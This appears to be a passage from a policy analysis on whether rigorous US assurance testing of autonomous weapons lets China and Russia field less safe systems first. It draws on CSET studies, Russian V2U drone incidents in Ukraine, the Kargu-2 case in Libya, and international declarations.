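The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other AI companies were ready to take over its work. Hegseth's view of military AI as a race implies a similar argument about countries: if the United States holds back autonomous weapons until they pass strict tests, China and Russia will field worse ones first. This argument holds only if four claims are true.

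| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Strict assurance delays American autonomous weapons | A weapon that was otherwise ready and waited only for tests or approvals |
| Rivals with weaker assurance field theirs first | Fielding dates, and signs that the rivals tested less |
| The American delay makes rivals field weapons they would not have fielded, or more of them | Rivals' plans or orders that changed because of the delay |
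| The world's weapons are less safe as a result | The number of weapons in use and how often they attack the wrong thing |

The first claim has little support so far, because no public record shows that tests or senior review held back an American autonomous weapon that was otherwise ready.

If the United States delays fielding a weapon to test it, the average weapon in use can become less safe even as the number of wrong attacks falls. Suppose the United States could field 100 drones now that would attack the wrong object on 3 percent of missions, or spend another year testing them. Its rivals already have 100 drones that make this mistake on 4 percent of missions. If every drone flies once, fielding now leads to 7 wrong attacks in 200 missions, or 3.5 percent. Waiting leads to 4 in 100, or 4 percent. Waiting increases the number of wrong attacks only if it prompts rivals to field more than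 75 extra drones. (The example ignores any battles the United States might lose for lack of drones.) Most of the argument against waiting therefore depends on whether rivals respond to an American delay.

### What Chinese military writers say about testing

Some of the best public evidence about Chinese assurance of military AI comes from China's defence journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and defence-industry authors wrote 16.

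Many of their complaints would be familiar in the Pentagon. They wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario, that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. Some wanted standard datasets for evaluating AI-guided missiles and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. Others wanted manufacturers to test each part of a system before connecting the parts. They also feared that soldiers would use an untrustworthy system badly or not at all. Schmidt and Guertin make a similar point about American troops.

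China's military also has little combat data for training AI, because the country has not fought a war in more than four decades. Several writers warned that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. According to one naval academy paper, some military data had still not been digitized. The shortage of combat data should also make tests less informative, since testers have to guess what an enemy's jamming and decoys will look like.

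These articles are several years old, and their writers may not have known about secret programmes or felt free to criticise them. Bresnick also counts recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism could damage a writer's career. This is reasonable but could exaggerate the problem. GAO, for example, regularly recommends better testing to the Pentagon, which already tests a great deal.

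A shortage of good tests could slow China's adoption of military AI if commanders refuse to use systems until someone shows that they work. China would then have the same bottleneck as the United States, and perhaps a worse one. If commanders use the systems anyway, China avoids that delay but has less assurance that the systems work. The articles contain evidence of the shortage but little evidence of how commanders respond to it.

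China's public rules mostly concern human control. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI, so he had reason to make China sound more careful. DT Next reports that the PLA's newspaper prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Chen writes in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its forces and that researchers kept a virtual commander inside a laboratory.

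In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the military can keep its promise to leave human commanders in control. Even if it does, an officer who approves every strike can still be relying on software that nobody has tested properly.

### What China is buying, and why

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many contracts allowed only three to six months for the work.

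Such deadlines leave little time for live testing. At five trials a week, the rate assumed for the Army's drone, six months allows 130 trials. If all of them succeeded, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 2.3 percent. But many of the requests were probably for prototypes, and none was for a major weapon, so the PLA may test the successful prototypes for much longer. Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which suggests some caution about new suppliers.

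Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the requests which projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. Earlier CSET research, which Bresnick cites, found that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged robots at a parade in September 2025, but the display could not show whether the machines choose their own targets or how often they are wrong.

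This evidence does not show that China fielded AI first. Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed thought the United States was ahead, and US forces have since used Maven throughout an air campaign. China also faces obstacles besides testing. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists shortages of talent and trustworthy data, and Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* cites centralised decision-making and reliance on foreign chips.

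China also has reasons to hurry that don't depend on how soon the Pentagon fields its weapons. Yuan (2026) writes that Chinese analysts see a first-mover advantage in AI and a chance of "overtaking on a curve". Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA does not fully trust its officers' judgement and hopes software will compensate.

An American delay could still encourage China by making the United States look easier to overtake. However, Bresnick found some writers who drew a different lesson. They believed the United States had postponed expanding its uncrewed forces until its systems could work together, and they cited this to argue that China needed common standards too. A few journal articles are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, but they show that a rival can copy restraint instead of exploiting it.

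### Russia tests its drones in combat

Russia fits the second claim better, because it has probably fielded a drone that picks its own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* bases this on Ukrainian examinations of the V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that could have connected them to an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried a small Nvidia computer and reportedly used the YOLOv5 object detector to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people.

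Ukraine has an interest in publicising such weapons, particularly when they contain Western chips. But a missing modem is fairly easy to verify, and an operator probably could not have chosen a new target for a drone that had no modem.

Much of the V2U's testing seems to have taken place in combat. By June 2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But a drone without a radio cannot transmit data about what it attacked, so unless another aircraft observes the attack, engineers learn only that the drone did not return.

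The V2U's known performance is worrying. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence of group decision-making, but it could also be evidence of a serious fault of the kind that the tests in Directive 3000.09 are meant to catch. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. But both armies also travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw soldiers get in.

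On 6 July 2026 an AI-guided drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), reporting for The New York Times, writes that the drone hit a wall while flying toward the station. The Insider adds that operators had chosen the station, but the software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target at the end of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) calls the guidance system experimental. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believed these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. That may be wrong, because CSIS had already linked Russia's V2U drone to civilian casualties.

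More testing might have revealed that the drone could not steer around a building, but fixing that fault would have made it more likely to reach the propane tanks, and the explosion might have killed more people. Assurance helps a weapon do what its users intend, so it protects civilians only when the users intend to spare them. This weakens the fourth claim in the displacement argument, because Russian weapons could become more reliable without becoming any safer for Ukrainians.

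Most Russian drones with AI are simpler than the V2U. A pilot chooses the target for a Molniya, a plywood-and-foam drone, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not identify it as a tank or anything else. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated attack drone. A Molniya costs between $300 and $5,000, and a Lancet about $50,000.

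Russia's Lancet attack drone has also had reliability problems. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers turned to fibre-optic drones partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. As in Ukraine, unreliable software slowed autonomy even where formal testing did not.

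### Does Russia have any formal assurance?

Russia demands some evidence that a weapon works before buying it in bulk. According to CSIS, volunteers and small companies build prototypes, units try them in combat, and the state pays for mass production of those that work. Since August 2025 the arms maker Kalashnikov and a volunteer group have also been evaluating independent designs for larger-scale production. This process can show that a drone is useful, but it gives those involved little reason to count attacks on the wrong people.

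Russia's formal rules are less developed. A draft AI law published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. A separate draft strategy would expand test ranges and create a certification system for drones and AI-enabled autonomous systems, with both military and civilian requirements. The strategy also aims to replace foreign parts, so certification could favour Russian components as much as reliable ones.

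Russia now seems to be testing some autonomous weapons in attacks on Ukrainian cities. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. She also reports that Russia has been launching jet-powered drones in daytime, when they are less effective, and that analysts think the aim is to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia is accepting less effective attacks to collect data that an American programme would seek on a test range. But the analysts are inferring this motive from the timing of the raids, and daylight attacks could also be meant to exhaust air defences or frighten civilians.

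American testing rules had little to do with Russia's development of these drones. Russia needed them to cope with Ukrainian jamming and the loss of satellite navigation, whatever the Pentagon was doing. If the United States had fielded such drones earlier, Russia might even have developed its own faster. One side's weapon can prompt the other to build one, and in that case a delay can slow both. After Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet in 2023, for example, a Ukrainian minister said his country would soon have its own version.

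### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Exports could spread poorly tested weapons further than Russia's own forces do. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. It may have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020, during fighting between the Turkish-backed government and the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

The suspicion comes from the UN Panel of Experts' final report, which accompanied its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said these weapons could attack without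 a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

That wording leaves several questions open:

- **Did the drones choose their own targets?** The panel described how someone had programmed them but did not say that any particular attack took place without an operator. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel heavily implied it.
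- **Did they kill anyone?** The panel reported significant casualties, but the battle also involved howitzers, rockets and other drones.
- **Who launched them?** Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2, but Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* says it was unclear who had deployed the drones.
- **Could the drone do it at all?** Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a denial from STM, the manufacturer. Yet STM's own publicity had described machine learning that let the drone respond to targets including a "vehicle, person etc."

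Debris is unlikely to show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same either way. Investigators would need the drone's software settings and flight records, or honest testimony from its operators.

The case is also poor evidence of displacement. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that STM is state-owned, and the panel says Turkey brought the technology into a war in which it was backing one side, which is enough to explain the drone's presence. Libya was under a UN arms embargo, so an American company could not simply have competed for an order. Blaming American assurance would require evidence that Turkey or its Libyan allies wanted an American equivalent and could not get it because it was still in testing.

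The United States' reluctance to sell Turkey armed drones such as the Predator may have encouraged Turkey to develop its own. But the Predator was already in service, and the obstacle was export policy rather than unfinished tests.

### Exported parts and designs

An exporter's tests may also cover only part of the weapon that reaches the battlefield. A 2025 Tom's Hardware article, *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, described a Russian version of Iran's Shahed drone that reportedly identified targets by itself. The design came from Iran and the computer from an American company. Even if both had passed all their makers' tests, those tests would not have covered the targeting software Russia added.

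CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States and less than 9 percent from China. Nvidia says its computer is not available in Russia or designed for military use, but Semafor reports that buyers can get it through resale markets. These components are more clearly connected to Russian autonomous weapons than any delay in American testing is. The trade is difficult to restrict because the same computers go into civilian robots.

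### Whether buyers prefer proven weapons

A counterargument to the displacement argument is that careful testing wins customers. A government that buys an unreliable weapon wastes its money and endangers its own troops. An ally has a further reason to ask for test evidence, because its aircraft may have to fly near the weapon, as allied crews did near Patriot batteries in Iraq.

Buyers look for proof that a weapon works, but that proof often comes from combat. Russia expands production of drones that have worked at the front, and the Pentagon based LUCAS on a drone already proven in war. If an American manufacturer spends two years testing a drone on a range while a competitor's drone is used in Ukraine, the competitor may have the more persuasive record, even if nobody has counted its drone's errors.

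Test results should matter more to buyers for faults that combat footage doesn't show. A manufacturer may publish a video of its drone destroying a tank, but is unlikely to publish one of the drone attacking an ambulance. A buyer who cared about such mistakes would want to know the number of trials, the conditions they were run under and every failure. The strongest evidence that test results win export orders would be a competition in which a government chose a weapon that was more expensive or would arrive later, and cited the weapon's test results as the reason.

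### What international commitments require

If every state demanded similar evidence, no state would fall behind by being strict. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 partly to build these shared expectations. It calls on states to define the uses of military AI clearly and to test it rigorously throughout its life. By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

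The declaration is not legally binding, sets no failure rate and does not require inspections. It probably had little effect on American testing, because the Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09, with more detailed requirements, the month before. It could matter more to a small military that has no rules of its own. It would be good evidence of an effect if a state introduced a testing requirement because of the declaration, or refused to buy a weapon that did not meet it.

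The ICRC wants binding rules, and in 2021 it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second prohibition would make testing a legal requirement, since a state could hardly claim to predict a weapon's effects without testing it. At the time, the ICRC thought its proposals matched military practice, because forces mostly used such weapons against objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. Drones that search for vehicles and people without a radio link depart from that practice.

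Verification would be hard under any agreement, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. But states could share testing methods without revealing their weapons. Bresnick suggests that the United States and China discuss standards for testing military AI, though their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, exposed tensions. Probasco and colleagues consider binding commitments unlikely but think talks could help set minimum technical standards for software that advises commanders. Taking part would serve each country's own interests, because a false warning from the other's software could start a war neither wants.
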